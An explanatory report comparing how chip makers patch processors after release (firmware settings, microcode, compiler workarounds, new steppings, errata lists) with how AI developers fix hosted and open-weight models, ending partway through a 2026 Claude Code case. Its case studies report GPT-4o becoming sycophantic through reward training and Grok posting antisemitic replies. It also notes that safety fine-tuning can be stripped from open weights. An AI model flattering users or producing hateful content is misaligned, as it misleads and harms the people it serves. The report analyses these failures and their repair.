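# Fixing AI models after release, compared with unfixable bugs in computer chips

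## What it means to fix a chip or an AI model after release

Processors and AI models are released with faults that their makers missed or accepted. By the time someone finds a serious fault, millions of people may depend on the product, and the maker has fewer ways to fix it than it had during design. A processor's manufacturer can still change some of the code that runs on and around the circuits, but not the circuits themselves. An AI developer's options depend mostly on whether the model runs on servers the developer controls or on the machines of people who have downloaded it.

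### What can still change in a processor

A processor is a piece of silicon with billions of transistors, tiny electronic switches, joined by many layers of wiring. Li (2023) describes how chips are made in *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing*, written for ASML, a company that builds chip-printing machines. The factory lays a thin film of material on a polished silicon disc, the wafer, and coats it with a light-sensitive substance. A machine shines ultraviolet light through a reticle, a plate that holds the pattern for that layer, and the light alters the coating wherever it lands. The factory washes away part of the coating, etches the pattern, and fires ions into the silicon to control how it conducts electricity. It repeats this cycle many times, then saws the wafer into chips and packages each one. According to ASML's *How microchips are made*, a modern chip can have up to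 100 layers and can take up to four months to go from design to mass production.

The finished design is therefore a physical structure, most of it buried under other layers. A correction needs a new pattern and another run through the factory, and it benefits only the chips made in that run. Manufacturers number these revisions and call each one a stepping. Koppe, Kollenda and colleagues (2019) write in *Reverse Engineering x86 Processor Microcode* that correcting fixed circuitry means modifying the hardware, which is too expensive to do for processors already in people's computers.

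However, some of a processor's behaviour comes from microcode rather than fixed circuitry. A program is a long series of instructions such as "add" or "divide". Dedicated circuits handle the simple and frequent ones. For a complicated instruction, the processor fetches a sequence of smaller steps, called microcode, from a memory on the chip. Each step holds the control signals for one tick of the clock. Most microcode is stored in read-only memory, but Intel (since 1995) and AMD (since 1999) have added a small rewritable memory beside it. Koppe and colleagues link this change to the embarrassment of the 1994 Pentium division bug.

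A microcode update is a small file that fills this rewritable memory. It contains replacement steps and a set of triggers. When the processor reaches a trigger, such as the start of a faulty instruction, control jumps from the read-only memory to the replacement steps. These might clean up the numbers the instruction is about to use, then return control to the original microcode. The space is small, so an update can redirect only a limited amount of microcode. Some faults don't pass through microcode at all. The update mechanism can also be faulty, as it was on the K7, AMD's first processor with the feature.

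The rewritable memory also loses its contents whenever the processor resets, so something has to load the update again at every start. Usually this is the firmware, the software on the computer's main board that gets the machine running. In its guidance on microcode updates, Intel recommends that the processor load the update before it runs the first firmware instruction. The operating system, such as Windows or Linux, then loads a newer version if it has one. Yu, Petkov and Raj write in *The Linux Microcode Loader* that one use of loading updates from the operating system is to update older computers whose manufacturers have ended support.

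Firmware and operating systems can also help by switching off a faulty feature or steering programs around it. Programmers can sometimes recompile their software so that it never issues the sequence of instructions that triggers the bug. But many devices start up from a boot ROM, which holds code written into the chip at the factory that later updates cannot change.

### What can still change in an AI system

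A language model's counterpart to a chip's circuits is a very large set of numbers called weights, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers set these weights. During pre-training, the model is exposed to billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a narrower set of data, and alternate between training and testing until it does what they want.

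A model's weights are numbers in a computer file, so whoever controls the file can change any of them, but it is hard to know what changes to make. No engineer chose the numbers, and a developer who sees a bad answer cannot normally find the few weights responsible and correct them as a programmer would correct a line of code. Developers usually train the model further and test it again. Chip engineers have nearly the reverse problem, since they may know exactly which circuit is at fault but have no way to change it.

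People rarely use weights on their own. Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model from a system, with GPT-5 as their example of a model and ChatGPT as the system that joins several models to a chat window, web access and other software. Several of these surrounding parts can change without any retraining:

- The system prompt is a text that the developer places ahead of the user's words. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, attaches one to every conversation in its apps and revises it from time to time, according to Anthropic's *System prompts*.
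- Input and output filters check what goes into the model and what comes out, and block material that the developer has ruled out.
- Serving software runs the weights on the servers and passes requests to them. It also determines which version of a model answers, and which tools the model can use.

A hosted model runs on servers owned by its developer or another provider. Users reach it through an app or an API, an interface that lets their own software send requests, and they never possess the weights. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Many people who download the weights do alter them. The NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, lists these methods: fine-tuning on new data, storing the weights at lower precision to save memory, removing some weights, and merging several models into one. Each method produces a derivative model and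 generally takes far less money and skill than training from scratch. The distinction between hosted and open-weight models is not always sharp, because some developers let customers fine-tune a hosted model through the API and so get a derivative without holding its weights.

### Repair, mitigation, rollback, withdrawal and recall

A repair removes the cause of a flaw, while a mitigation leaves the cause in place and makes the flaw harder to trigger or less harmful. *When a Patch is Not Enough* (2018), usually called *HardFails*, describes a microcode update for a mistake in hardwired circuits as a "symptomatic" fix, which works around the fault and often slows the processor down. If the mistake is in the microcode itself, the update replaces the faulty steps and can fairly be called a repair.

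Manufacturers do not always keep the two apart. Intel (2026), in a July list of known defects in its Core Series 3 processors, uses the label "Fixed" for a defect that it has dealt with in hardware, firmware or software alike. (It applies that label to one entry of 37 and "No Fix" to the rest.)

A filter on an AI model is a mitigation, since it leaves the model unchanged. Only new weights could amount to a repair, and even then it can be hard to tell whether they do. Bengio and colleagues report that people who hold a model's weights can undo its earlier safety fine-tuning. If the unwanted behaviour comes back that easily, the fine-tuning probably suppressed it without removing its cause.

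Rollback means returning an earlier version of a hosted model to service. It is quick if the developer has kept the old version and the servers to run it, but it also brings back any faults the newer version had fixed. Nobody can roll back every downloaded copy of an open-weight model. Processors have only a rough equivalent. Intel warns that some microcode updates prevent an older one from being loaded, and that loading an older one may not undo everything the newer one changed.

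*Article 3* of the European Union's AI Act distinguishes between withdrawing and recalling an AI system. A withdrawal is any measure that aims to keep a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. A recall is any measure that aims to return a system already in use to its provider, take it out of service or disable it. Both definitions depend on the measure's aim, so an attempt that misses half the copies would still seem to count as a recall. The developer of a hosted model can do both at once by shutting off the servers. Returning a model file achieves very little because the sender can keep a copy.

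### Five questions to ask of any fix

Two fixes can go by the same name and do very different amounts of good. Most of the difference comes out in the answers to these questions:

1. Who can change the product?
2. How many of the running copies does the fix reach?
3. Does it remove the cause?
4. What does it cost in performance or function?
5. Can the person who holds the product undo it?

A manufacturer can issue a microcode update for a faulty circuit. On current processors, only the manufacturer can write one, because the chip checks a cryptographic signature before it accepts the file. Intel has signed its updates since 1995, and AMD introduced strong protection in 2011. Koppe and colleagues were able to write working microcode of their own for older AMD processors because those chips had no such check.

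The update reaches only the computers whose owners install a firmware or operating-system release that contains it, which may be far fewer than all the affected computers. It leaves the faulty circuit in place, and its extra checks can slow the chip. Each update generally includes all the previous ones, so an owner cannot easily accept one change and refuse another. Owners can, at least in principle, remove the update by restarting the machine without loading it, because a reset wipes the chip's rewritable memory.

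Only the developer can revise its system prompt, and the change applies to each new conversation in the developer's apps without users having to install anything. The change may still miss a large group of customers. Anthropic notes that its system prompt updates do not apply to the API, so businesses that have built their own products on the same model do not benefit from them. Revising the prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged. Its side effects are harder to measure than the loss of speed from a chip fix, since a sentence added to stop one kind of answer may also affect others. Users cannot delete the prompt, though some may find ways to phrase requests that get around it.

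### Three differences between chips and weights

Copying weights costs almost nothing, so the number of copies of a flawed open-weight model can keep rising after its developer has taken down the download page. The NTIA cites the French company Mistral AI, which released its Mixtral 8x7b model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing network with no central owner who could remove it. Every chip, however, has to be made in a factory, so the manufacturer knows roughly how many defective ones exist, and that number can only fall once production stops. Cheap copying also helps a developer that hosts its own model, because it can put corrected weights on all its servers without manufacturing anything. A chip maker with a corrected stepping still has to build the new chips and get them to customers.

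Anyone who holds a model's weights can also alter them, so derivatives of an open-weight model may not share the same flaws. One may have lost a flaw in fine-tuning, another may have a worse form of it, and the developer's correction for the original weights may not work on either. By contrast, Intel tells hardware and software designers to assume that every documented defect of a stepping is present on every chip of that stepping, so one workaround will suit them all. A holder of weights can also strip out a safeguard, or repair a flaw without waiting for the developer, whereas the owner of a processor can do very little of either.

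The last difference is in what counts as a flaw. A chip has a written specification, and an erratum is a design defect that makes the chip depart from it. Even a tiny departure is clearly an error. For example, one entry in Intel's list describes a USB port that may send 15 signals in a burst where the USB standard requires 16, with no known effect on how the port works.

AI developers have begun to publish documents with a similar purpose. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's Model Spec its "formal framework for model behavior". Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) contrasts two ways of guiding a model, setting clear rules and cultivating good judgment. When Anthropic announced the document, it said it wants its models to apply broad principles to new situations, though it granted that specific rules make a model more predictable. Anthropic concedes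 that the constitution is probably "unclear, underspecified, or even contradictory in certain cases" (quoted in thezvi, *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*). A model that gives a harmful answer may therefore have broken a rule, weighed two principles badly, or met a case the document does not cover, and people can reasonably disagree about which.

The contrast is less sharp than it looks, because a chip's specification can also change. Intel reserves the option of handling some defects by changing the documentation or specification to match the chip and leaving the chip as it is. An AI developer can likewise revise its description of how a model should behave to match what the model does.

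## How chip makers repair processors already in use

A manufacturer that decides not to rewrite the specification to match a faulty chip has four main ways to respond. It can change a firmware setting, issue a microcode update, get software makers to work around the fault, or correct the circuit in a new stepping. The first three can help people who already own the chip. A new stepping costs the most and mainly helps later buyers, so manufacturers tend to use it last. For many errata, manufacturers do none of the four.

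Faults reach shipped processors because nobody can test everything a processor might do. Sarangi, Narayanasamy and colleagues (2007) write in *Patching Processor Design Errors with Programmable Hardware* that validation and testing often take 50 to 70% of development time. Even so, makers discover tens or hundreds of design errors in almost every modern processor after shipping it. *ISAAC* (2025), a paper on speeding up these tests, notes that engineers can reach nearly 100% on their measures of test coverage and still miss a bug triggered by an unusual sequence of events.

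### Switching a feature off in firmware

Processors have control bits that turn features on and off or adjust how they work. The firmware sets many of these bits at start-up, so a new firmware release can disable a faulty feature without changing the rest of the chip. On the Pentium 4, for example, firmware could avoid one bug by disabling prefetching, which loads data the processor is likely to need soon.

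Some settings work around a bug without disabling any feature. On AMD's Athlon 64 and Opteron chips, for example, firmware could overcome erratum 98 by lengthening certain electrical signals. Many other settings disable a feature to avoid the bug. On the same chips, the workaround for erratum 133 switched off write combining, which groups small writes to memory into larger ones, and the workaround for erratum 78 switched off a power-saving feature. The feature stays off all the time, even if the bug would have appeared only once a year on that machine.

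The chip maker can't deliver the new setting alone. The company that built the computer or its main board has to include it in a firmware release, and the owner has to install that release. A setting also can't fix a fault that no control bit affects, or a fault in a feature that the processor can't run without.

### Microcode updates

Intel introduced updatable microcode with the Pentium Pro in 1995, and AMD did so with the K7 in 1999. Before these chips, a manufacturer that found a faulty instruction in processors it had already sold could turn off a feature, ask programmers to avoid the instruction, or replace the processors. With updatable microcode, it could send out a file that changed what the instruction did.

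According to Koppe and colleagues, AMD kept its chips' update feature secret until 2004, when it became public along with three updates for the K8 chips. AMD began publishing its updates with the later K10 design, which let Linux load them too.

Updates can't fix faults outside the microcode, and they can change only a little of the microcode itself. The update file for the K8 and K10 has room for eight triggers, so it can intercept the original microcode at no more than eight places.

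Gabriele Svelto, who sorts through Firefox crash reports, points out two more limits. Microcode can rarely fix a bug on a critical path, one of the slowest chains of logic in the chip, because there is no time for an extra check. Some updates also work only if the processor loads them at start-up, because it may be too late to reconfigure the processor once the operating system loads. In that case, an owner who gets updates only through Windows or Linux has to wait for new firmware.

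A fix can also slow a processor out of proportion to the bug. On AMD's Athlon 64 and Opteron, an old instruction called AAM, which adjusts decimal numbers after a multiplication, could give a wrong result if it came too soon after a division or another AAM. A microcode update could prevent this by inserting a pause, but it would do so every time a program used AAM, even though only a few of those uses were at risk.

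### Workarounds in compilers and operating systems

AMD suggested that programmers work around the AAM bug by putting enough harmless instructions between the two that clashed. A compiler, the program that turns source code into processor instructions, can do this automatically.

A compiler workaround protects only recompiled programs. Older copies still contain the dangerous instruction sequence, and every compiler for that processor needs its own version of the workaround. Sarangi and colleagues therefore expect such workarounds to succeed mostly where a processor has a single operating system and compiler. Their example is DEC, a computer maker that worked around hardware errors in its released processors by rearranging programs at the last stage of building them. DEC could do this because it controlled both the operating system and the compilers.

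An operating system can protect programs from chip bugs even if the programs aren't recompiled, for instance by starting devices in a safe order or refusing certain settings. It first has to know which chips need a workaround. AMD processors have a register where firmware can record whether the operating system should apply a workaround, using one bit for each erratum.

Arm, which designs processors that other companies build into their chips, sorts its errata partly by whether a workaround exists. Deacon (2015) lists the categories in *Silicon Errata and Software Workarounds*, part of the Linux documentation. Category A is for critical errors with no viable workaround, B is for significant or critical errors with an acceptable workaround, and C is for minor errors that Arm doesn't expect in normal operation. Category B errors are the ones that may require special treatment in Linux.

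Intel's official workaround for the Pentium F00F bug was especially odd. In November 1997, word spread online that a single invalid instruction, whose encoding gave the bug its name, could freeze a Pentium computer. Any user could run the instruction, so one person could halt a shared machine for everybody. The freeze did not permanently damage the chip and a restart cleared it, but users could lose unsaved work.

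When a processor encounters an invalid instruction, it should look up a handler in a table in memory and run that instead. The faulty Pentium locked its connection to memory as it read the table. The connection would stay locked until a matching write arrived, which never happened, so the processor stopped.

These chips had no updatable microcode, which Intel introduced with the Pentium Pro, a different design that didn't have the bug. Intel instead asked the makers of operating systems to split the table across two pages, the blocks in which an operating system manages memory. They were to mark the first page, which held the entry for invalid instructions, as missing.

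When the processor looked up that entry, it now found the page missing and had to look up the handler for missing pages too. The extra memory traffic released the lock. The operating system then detected the invalid instruction and handled it as usual. A second official version marked the page as read-only, which took less new code but didn't suit every operating system.

Intel knew of no commercial software that produced the instruction, so most home users were unlikely to encounter it by accident. People running shared machines needed the workaround most, but they got it only when they updated the operating system.

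### A new stepping

Intel removed the F00F bug from the circuits in the Pentium's B2 stepping, a revision of the chip released around 1999. Sarangi and colleagues call a new stepping the most effective option but also the most expensive, because it takes engineering time, requires new reticles and delays getting chips to market. They warn that it can introduce new errors.

When a bug can't be fixed in chips already sold, the manufacturer has to replace them, as Intel did after the Pentium division bug, at a cost of $475 million.

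A new stepping can in principle correct any design error, but a revised chip may keep nearly all the errata of the one before. The November guide to the EPYC 9004 server processors (AMD, 2025) covers two revisions of the chip, one of them for models with extra cache memory. It lists 66 errata, 63 of which affect both revisions.

### Reading an entry in an errata list

AMD gives each erratum a number, a title and four fields. Erratum 1155 is about servers that divide one processor among several virtual machines. Its fields run as follows:

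- Description: devices such as network cards can read and write memory directly. A unit called the IOMMU normally translates the addresses they use, but it also has a pass-through mode. With virtualisation on and the IOMMU in this mode, requests to three particular ranges of addresses fail.
- Potential effect on system: the device receives an error, which AMD calls a "target abort".
- Suggested workaround: system software must mark a block of addresses as reserved. The block is 4 gigabytes long, lies just below the one-terabyte mark, and contains all three ranges.
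- Fix planned: "No fix planned".

The workaround is a good one because the fault never appears if nothing uses those addresses, and the server loses only a small part of the addresses available to it. "No fix planned" therefore seems to mean that AMD doesn't intend to change the silicon, though it still helps customers avoid the fault.

AMD gives the same status to all of the first 24 errata in the guide. One of them, erratum 1441, can corrupt data that a device is writing to memory. AMD's only advice is that system software "may contain the workaround".

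AMD (2025) also lists erratum 1155, with the same workaround and status, in its July guide to the newer EPYC 9005 server chips. Of the 45 errata in that guide, 13 appear in the EPYC 9004 guide under the same numbers. Two more have the same titles as entries in the older guide but different numbers.

### How many errata have a workaround

Repeated entries make errata hard to count. Researchers at ETH Zürich built *RemembERR* (2022), a database of the public errata for Intel Core and AMD processors from 2008 to 2022. They gathered 2,563 entries, compared the titles, and checked likely duplicates by hand. This reduced the 2,057 Intel entries to 743 distinct errata and the 506 AMD entries to 385, for a total of 1,128.

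Two researchers then separately labelled each erratum's trigger, setting and effect, and went over their disagreements in seven rounds. According to the *RemembERR* project page, 35.9% of Intel's errata and 28.1% of AMD's have no suggested workaround. Some bugs persisted across 11 generations of processors.

The labels also help explain how the bugs got past testing. About half (49%) need at least two different kinds of trigger together, so a test that varies one condition at a time would miss many of these bugs. Most customers would rarely encounter them either. The most frequent triggers are changes to the processor's configuration, moves between power states, and power throttling.

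Sarangi and colleagues had studied a smaller and older sample, the 2005 errata lists for the AMD64 family (Athlon 64 and Opteron) and the Pentium 4. But they also recorded which workarounds meant giving up a feature.

| What the available workaround involves | AMD64 (63 errata) | Pentium 4 (109 errata) |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware, including microcode, with no feature disabled | 14.2% | 28.4% |
| Operating system or other software, with no feature disabled | 12.6% | 7.3% |
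| Disabling a feature, by any method | 42.4% | 27.3% |
| A watchdog timer, or nothing because the error is unimportant | 4.6% | 2.7% |
| No workaround | 25.3% | 33.9% |

The first three rows of Sarangi and colleagues' breakdown add up to the total that ordinary workarounds can patch, about 69% for AMD64 and 63% for the Pentium 4. At one point they give this total as 42.4% and 27.3%, but in their breakdown those figures cover only the workarounds that disable something.

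The shares of bugs with no workaround are close to those in *RemembERR*, even though the two studies examined different processors with different methods. For both companies, the share seems to have stayed at roughly a quarter to a third for a long time. Perhaps more surprisingly, a workaround often means losing a feature, which was the most common outcome on AMD64.

### Designing a chip that its maker can patch later

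Sarangi and colleagues proposed adding a small programmable detector to the processor so that manufacturers could treat hardware errors more like software bugs. After discovering an error, the manufacturer would send customers a "fingerprint" containing the conditions that cause it and the time within which they must all occur. The detector would monitor signals across the chip for that combination and start a recovery when it appeared.

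The Pentium 4, for example, had an error that could corrupt an internal register if the processor had to fetch a missing page of memory in the middle of a fast copying operation. The detector would flag the two events occurring together, and the processor would discard its unfinished work and restart from the last completed instruction. By then the page would have arrived, so the clash would be unlikely to recur.

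The chip could recover from other errors by inserting extra instructions, returning to a saved state, or handing control to a hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines. For the AAM bug, the chip would add a pause only when the instructions were too close together, so other uses of AAM would run at full speed.

The group estimated that these methods could patch 78% of the AMD64 errata and 69% of the Pentium 4 errata without losing features or speed. The detector would need to monitor 185 signals on the AMD64 and 270 on the Pentium 4, and would increase either chip's area by less than 0.1%.

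These are estimates from reading errata lists, and nobody had tested the detector on a shipped processor. The proposal centers on good detection, but more than half of the coverage also depends on the hypervisor, which has to carry out the recovery after the hardware detects a problem.

Designers also have to decide which signals to watch before they know what the bugs will be. The group used seven older processors as a guide to size the detector for a new one. This detector could cover more than 95% of the errors it would have covered if the designers had known every bug in advance.

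Hicks, Sturton and colleagues (2015), in *SPECS*, aimed to catch only the bugs that threaten security, including ones nobody had found yet. They read 301 errata for AMD processors made between 2006 and 2013 and judged 28 security-critical. An erratum met their test if an ordinary program or a virtual machine could use it to reach or control parts of the processor reserved for more trusted software. Where AMD's description left the trigger unclear, they counted the erratum only if they believed such a program could set it off.

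Software alone is a weak defence against these bugs, because a program that checks for a fault relies on the processor's protected settings, which the fault may have corrupted. SPECS therefore puts the checks in hardware. Each check enforces a rule from the specification. For example, the processor may enter its most privileged mode only after a reset or an exception (an event that interrupts the running program). If a change would break a rule, the hardware blocks it and passes control to recovery software.

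The group built these checks into an open-source processor and tested them on 14 bugs modelled on the kinds they had found. The checks caught 86% of the bugs and added less than 5% to the processor's area and power use. Unlike a fingerprint, such a rule can be written without knowing the bug in advance, but it does require a correct specification.

### Why most unfixed errata are tolerable

The first 24 entries in AMD's EPYC 9004 guide give a fair idea of which faults manufacturers leave unfixed. Fifteen have no workaround. AMD expects six of those to have no effect on the system, mostly because properly written software would never trigger them. Another six lead to wrong or missing information in error reports or performance measurements. Of the remaining three, one can make a disk connect at a lower speed, one can cause collisions on a bus that helps manage the machine, and one can log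 a false error on a link to another device.

The most serious of the 24 errata are 1441, which can corrupt data, and 1431, which can hang the system. AMD refers to a system software workaround for both. So a missing workaround often means that none is needed, and the *RemembERR* percentages don't measure the share of errata that are both dangerous and impossible to work around.

Owners can also live with some faults that look serious. Techzine's *Chip errata* page describes a timer bug that makes AMD's EPYC Rome processors stop after 1,044 days, or almost three years, unless someone restarts them. A restart for routine maintenance would prevent this. A new stepping would be expensive and could introduce new errors, for very little gain.

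Sarangi and colleagues took errata more seriously, classing about 90% of those in their sample as important, although their own figures come to about 83% for the Pentium 4. Their definition was broad. An erratum counted as important if it could occur on a customer's machine and the manufacturer hadn't dismissed it, or if it had appeared only in the manufacturer's testing and the manufacturer planned to fix it. An error could meet that definition even if it appeared on only one computer in a million, and the lists contained little information about how often each error occurred.

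A bug's rarity is a weaker reason to leave it unfixed when an attacker wants to trigger it, because the attacker may be able to arrange conditions that would almost never come together by chance. The usual reasons for leaving a fault alone are much less convincing for the 28 security-critical errata in the SPECS study, which make up about 9% of the total.

### What the errata lists leave out

All of these studies depend on lists written by the manufacturers, who decide what goes into them. AMD deletes errata that affected early revisions of a processor and have since been resolved. Some fixed errata may therefore be missing from the guide, which makes it less surprising that none of the first 24 entries has a fix planned. At least for its Cortex-R52 processor, Arm (2023) instead lists all known errata since the first release.

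Comparing chip makers by the length of their bug lists is risky. Igor's Lab's *CPU Latest news* reports more than 150 remaining bugs for Intel's eighth-generation chips and 39 for AMD's Rome, and notes that AMD had removed the list of bugs it had fixed. The difference could come partly from better design at AMD, but also from different record-keeping. Intel gives customers its "current characterized errata", which presumably leaves out faults it is still investigating.

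A new chip may also have a short list of errata only because people have had less time to find its faults. Intel's *Specification Update* (2020) for its Core X processors gained 27 errata between November 2018 and February 2020.

AMD added 23 errata to the EPYC 9004 guide in November 2025, almost three years after the guide first came out. AMD (2025) had already published eight of them by March of that year in a guide to the newer EPYC 9005 chips. Anyone who checked only the EPYC 9004 guide had to wait at least eight months to read about them. AMD may have needed the time to confirm that the older chips had the same faults, or may have told large customers privately.

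## Repairing a model that its developer hosts

AI companies don't publish anything quite like a chip maker's errata list. The public record of flaws in hosted models comes mainly from status pages and from the accounts companies write after a failure that many users noticed, so it probably leaves out many faults that companies fix quietly. It does include dates, which can be used to work out how long each repair took. A developer can often change a hosted model for every user within a day, but may take weeks to find out what to change.

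### Finding the faulty layer

A bad answer can come from the serving software, the system prompt, a filter, fine-tuning or pretraining, and it may look the same to the user in every case.

In April 2024, some users complained that Claude 3 had got worse since its launch. Anthropic's Jason Clinton replied that tens of thousands of identical servers were loading the same unchanging model file and running the same software, and that he saw no way for drift to happen (quoted in Willison, 2024). The following year, faults in the serving software did make Claude worse, although nobody had changed the weights.

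Engineers can narrow down the cause by changing one layer at a time and keeping the rest the same. If a model works well through the API but badly in the developer's app, they can suspect the app's prompt or the software around the model. If an older version of the model does better with the same prompt, the fault probably lies in the later training. A fault that appears on only one type of chip points to the serving software. To test a prompt, engineers remove one line at a time and rerun the failed requests, a method called ablation. A fault that remains after all these changes may come from pretraining.

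### Choosing the fastest change

Developers often make a quick change first and a more thorough one later. The times below are rough. The public cases support the first four rows, and the last two are estimates.

| Change | Speed | Reach | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add or adjust a filter | Hours | Everything that passes through the filter | Lasts while the filter is in place, but the model can still produce the material |
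| Edit the system prompt | Hours | New conversations in the app or bot that uses the prompt | Weak, because users may get around it and later edits may undo it |
| Correct the serving software | Hours to two weeks | Every request to the corrected servers, including API requests | Good if the bug was in that software, though a later release can bring it back |
| Roll back to earlier weights | About a day | Everyone using the newer version | Removes the new flaw and restores any old ones |
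| Train the model further | Probably weeks, with testing | Everyone who moves to the new version | Uncertain, because training may only suppress the behaviour |
| Repeat pretraining on different data | Months | Everyone who moves to the new model | Potentially the best, at by far the highest cost |

### The GPT-4o rollback, April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

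OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that user feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear by Sunday. Late that night, staff edited the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday they started restoring the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

The flaw came from the model's later training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, and changed how the model handled memory and newer data. OpenAI had found each change beneficial by itself, but believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

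In OpenAI's tests before release, the model had done well on fixed sets of questions, and a small group of users who tried it had seemed to like it. None of the tests that decided the launch measured sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because of the positive results from users.

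User ratings were a particularly poor way to detect this flaw because people often enjoy being agreed with. The kind of feedback that had encouraged flattery in training could also make the flattering model look like an improvement in the trial.

The rollback removed the whole update, presumably including any real improvements. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions.

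### Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, also runs as a bot that replies to posts on the social network X. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation of why the bot praised Hitler. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to other code added old instructions to the bot's prompt. Staff noticed the bad replies the next morning.

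xAI first tried to limit the damage. That day, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025), Grok's account announced that the company was removing posts and had acted to block hate speech before the bot could publish it. At 3:13 p.m., about 16 hours after the update, xAI switched the bot off. The time comes from a copy of xAI's full statement on a Dutch website, *Groks instructies*.

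xAI used ablation to trace the behaviour to three of the added instructions. One told Grok to be blunt and not to worry about offending "politically correct" people. The others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human in an engaging way. xAI concluded that these lines led Grok to go along with extremist posts in a thread when it should have refused or disagreed.

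The company deleted the instructions and tested the bot on simulations of the posts that had triggered the problem. This was a sensible check, although it could only cover triggers xAI already knew about.

xAI did not say directly why its usual tests had missed the problem. It described testing each new model alone and then again as part of the bot, with the bot's system prompt. The faulty instructions came from an update to neither the model nor the prompt file, so they may have bypassed both tests.

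This was the second such failure in two months. Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* recounts that in May, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of Grok's prompt for a run of replies about "white genocide" in South Africa. The company then promised checks to stop anyone from changing the prompt without review. After the July posts, members of Congress wrote to xAI to ask what those checks were (*Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025, published by Senator Hickenlooper's office).

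People at xAI also gave different accounts of whether the problem was in the underlying model. In an August letter obtained by Jewish Insider, Lily Lim, the company's head of legal affairs, called it "a bug, plain and simple". She said the bug was in the software connecting Grok to X and had not affected the underlying model. But Wendling (2025) reported in *Bacon joins probe into Musk and Grok AI over allegations of antisemitism* that Musk had posted in July that the team spent several hours on the system prompt without solving the problem. Musk blamed "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level".

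Both explanations could be partly right. The old instructions explain why Grok changed overnight. But they only told it to be blunt, so the praise for Hitler must have come from the posts Grok was reading, from its training, or from both. Deleting the instructions removed the trigger but didn't change anything the model had learned.

xAI released a new model, Grok 4, that same week and was soon editing its prompt too. When users asked for its opinion on a sensitive subject, Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's views. xAI added an instruction against this, along with a note that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works", according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk's views* (2025). Another problem arose when users asked for Grok's surname. It had none, so it searched the web and found jokes about the Hitler episode. Willison (2025) notes that xAI told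 the model to avoid such searches and later added the words "even when asked", presumably because the first wording hadn't been enough.

### Claude's serving bugs, August and September 2025

In the summer of 2025, three bugs in the serving software made Claude's answers worse. Anthropic took about a month to fix the first. The dates come from Anthropic's status page, *Model output quality* (2025), and a condensed copy of its postmortem, McAllister's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025).

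The first bug, which appeared on 5 August, sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer conversations. At first it affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work among its servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour two days later. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, the user's next requests tended to go there too. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September, but the fix did not reach every platform until 18 September.

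The second bug, a wrong setting introduced on 25 August, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

The third was harder to find. A language model gives a probability to each token, or piece of text, that could come next. To save time, the servers used an approximate method of picking the most likely tokens. A bug in the compiler that prepared this code for Google's TPU chips sometimes caused the method to drop the most likely token.

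In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers added a workaround for a related fault, and it hid this bug without their knowing. In August 2025, they removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the cause of that fault, which exposed the deeper bug. The same request could then succeed once and fail the next time, and the results could change when engineers turned on their debugging tools. Anthropic eventually switched to an exact method, which was slightly less efficient. Chip makers accept a similar tradeoff when a microcode update slows a processor.

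User complaints alerted Anthropic to the problem. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, quotes the company's explanation that its evaluations missed the decline partly because "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes". Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. Each bug had different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause. When complaints increased on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routing change.

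Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, run continuously on the servers that customers use. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a criticism of this plan from Mike Hearn, a commenter on Hacker News. Hearn was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately. The criticism is fair for at least the third bug, because a test could have compared the approximate method with an exact calculation. Such a test might still have missed a bug that came and went as conditions changed.

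It was also hard to tell when the repair was complete. On 9 September, Anthropic listed two issues as resolved. Three days later it added that the second issue had also affected an older model, Opus 3. It also reversed the suspect change for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although engineers had not been able to reproduce the bug there.

A chip designer can assume that an erratum is present on every processor of the same stepping. Copies of a hosted model have identical weights, but a fault can appear on some servers and not others. For example, the routing bug never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service.

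### Fixes that cause new faults

Claude Code got worse again in March and April 2026, this time because of changes meant to improve it. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* identifies three:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning, because the program sometimes seemed to freeze while the model thought. Users said that the answers had become less intelligent, and Anthropic restored the old setting on 7 April.
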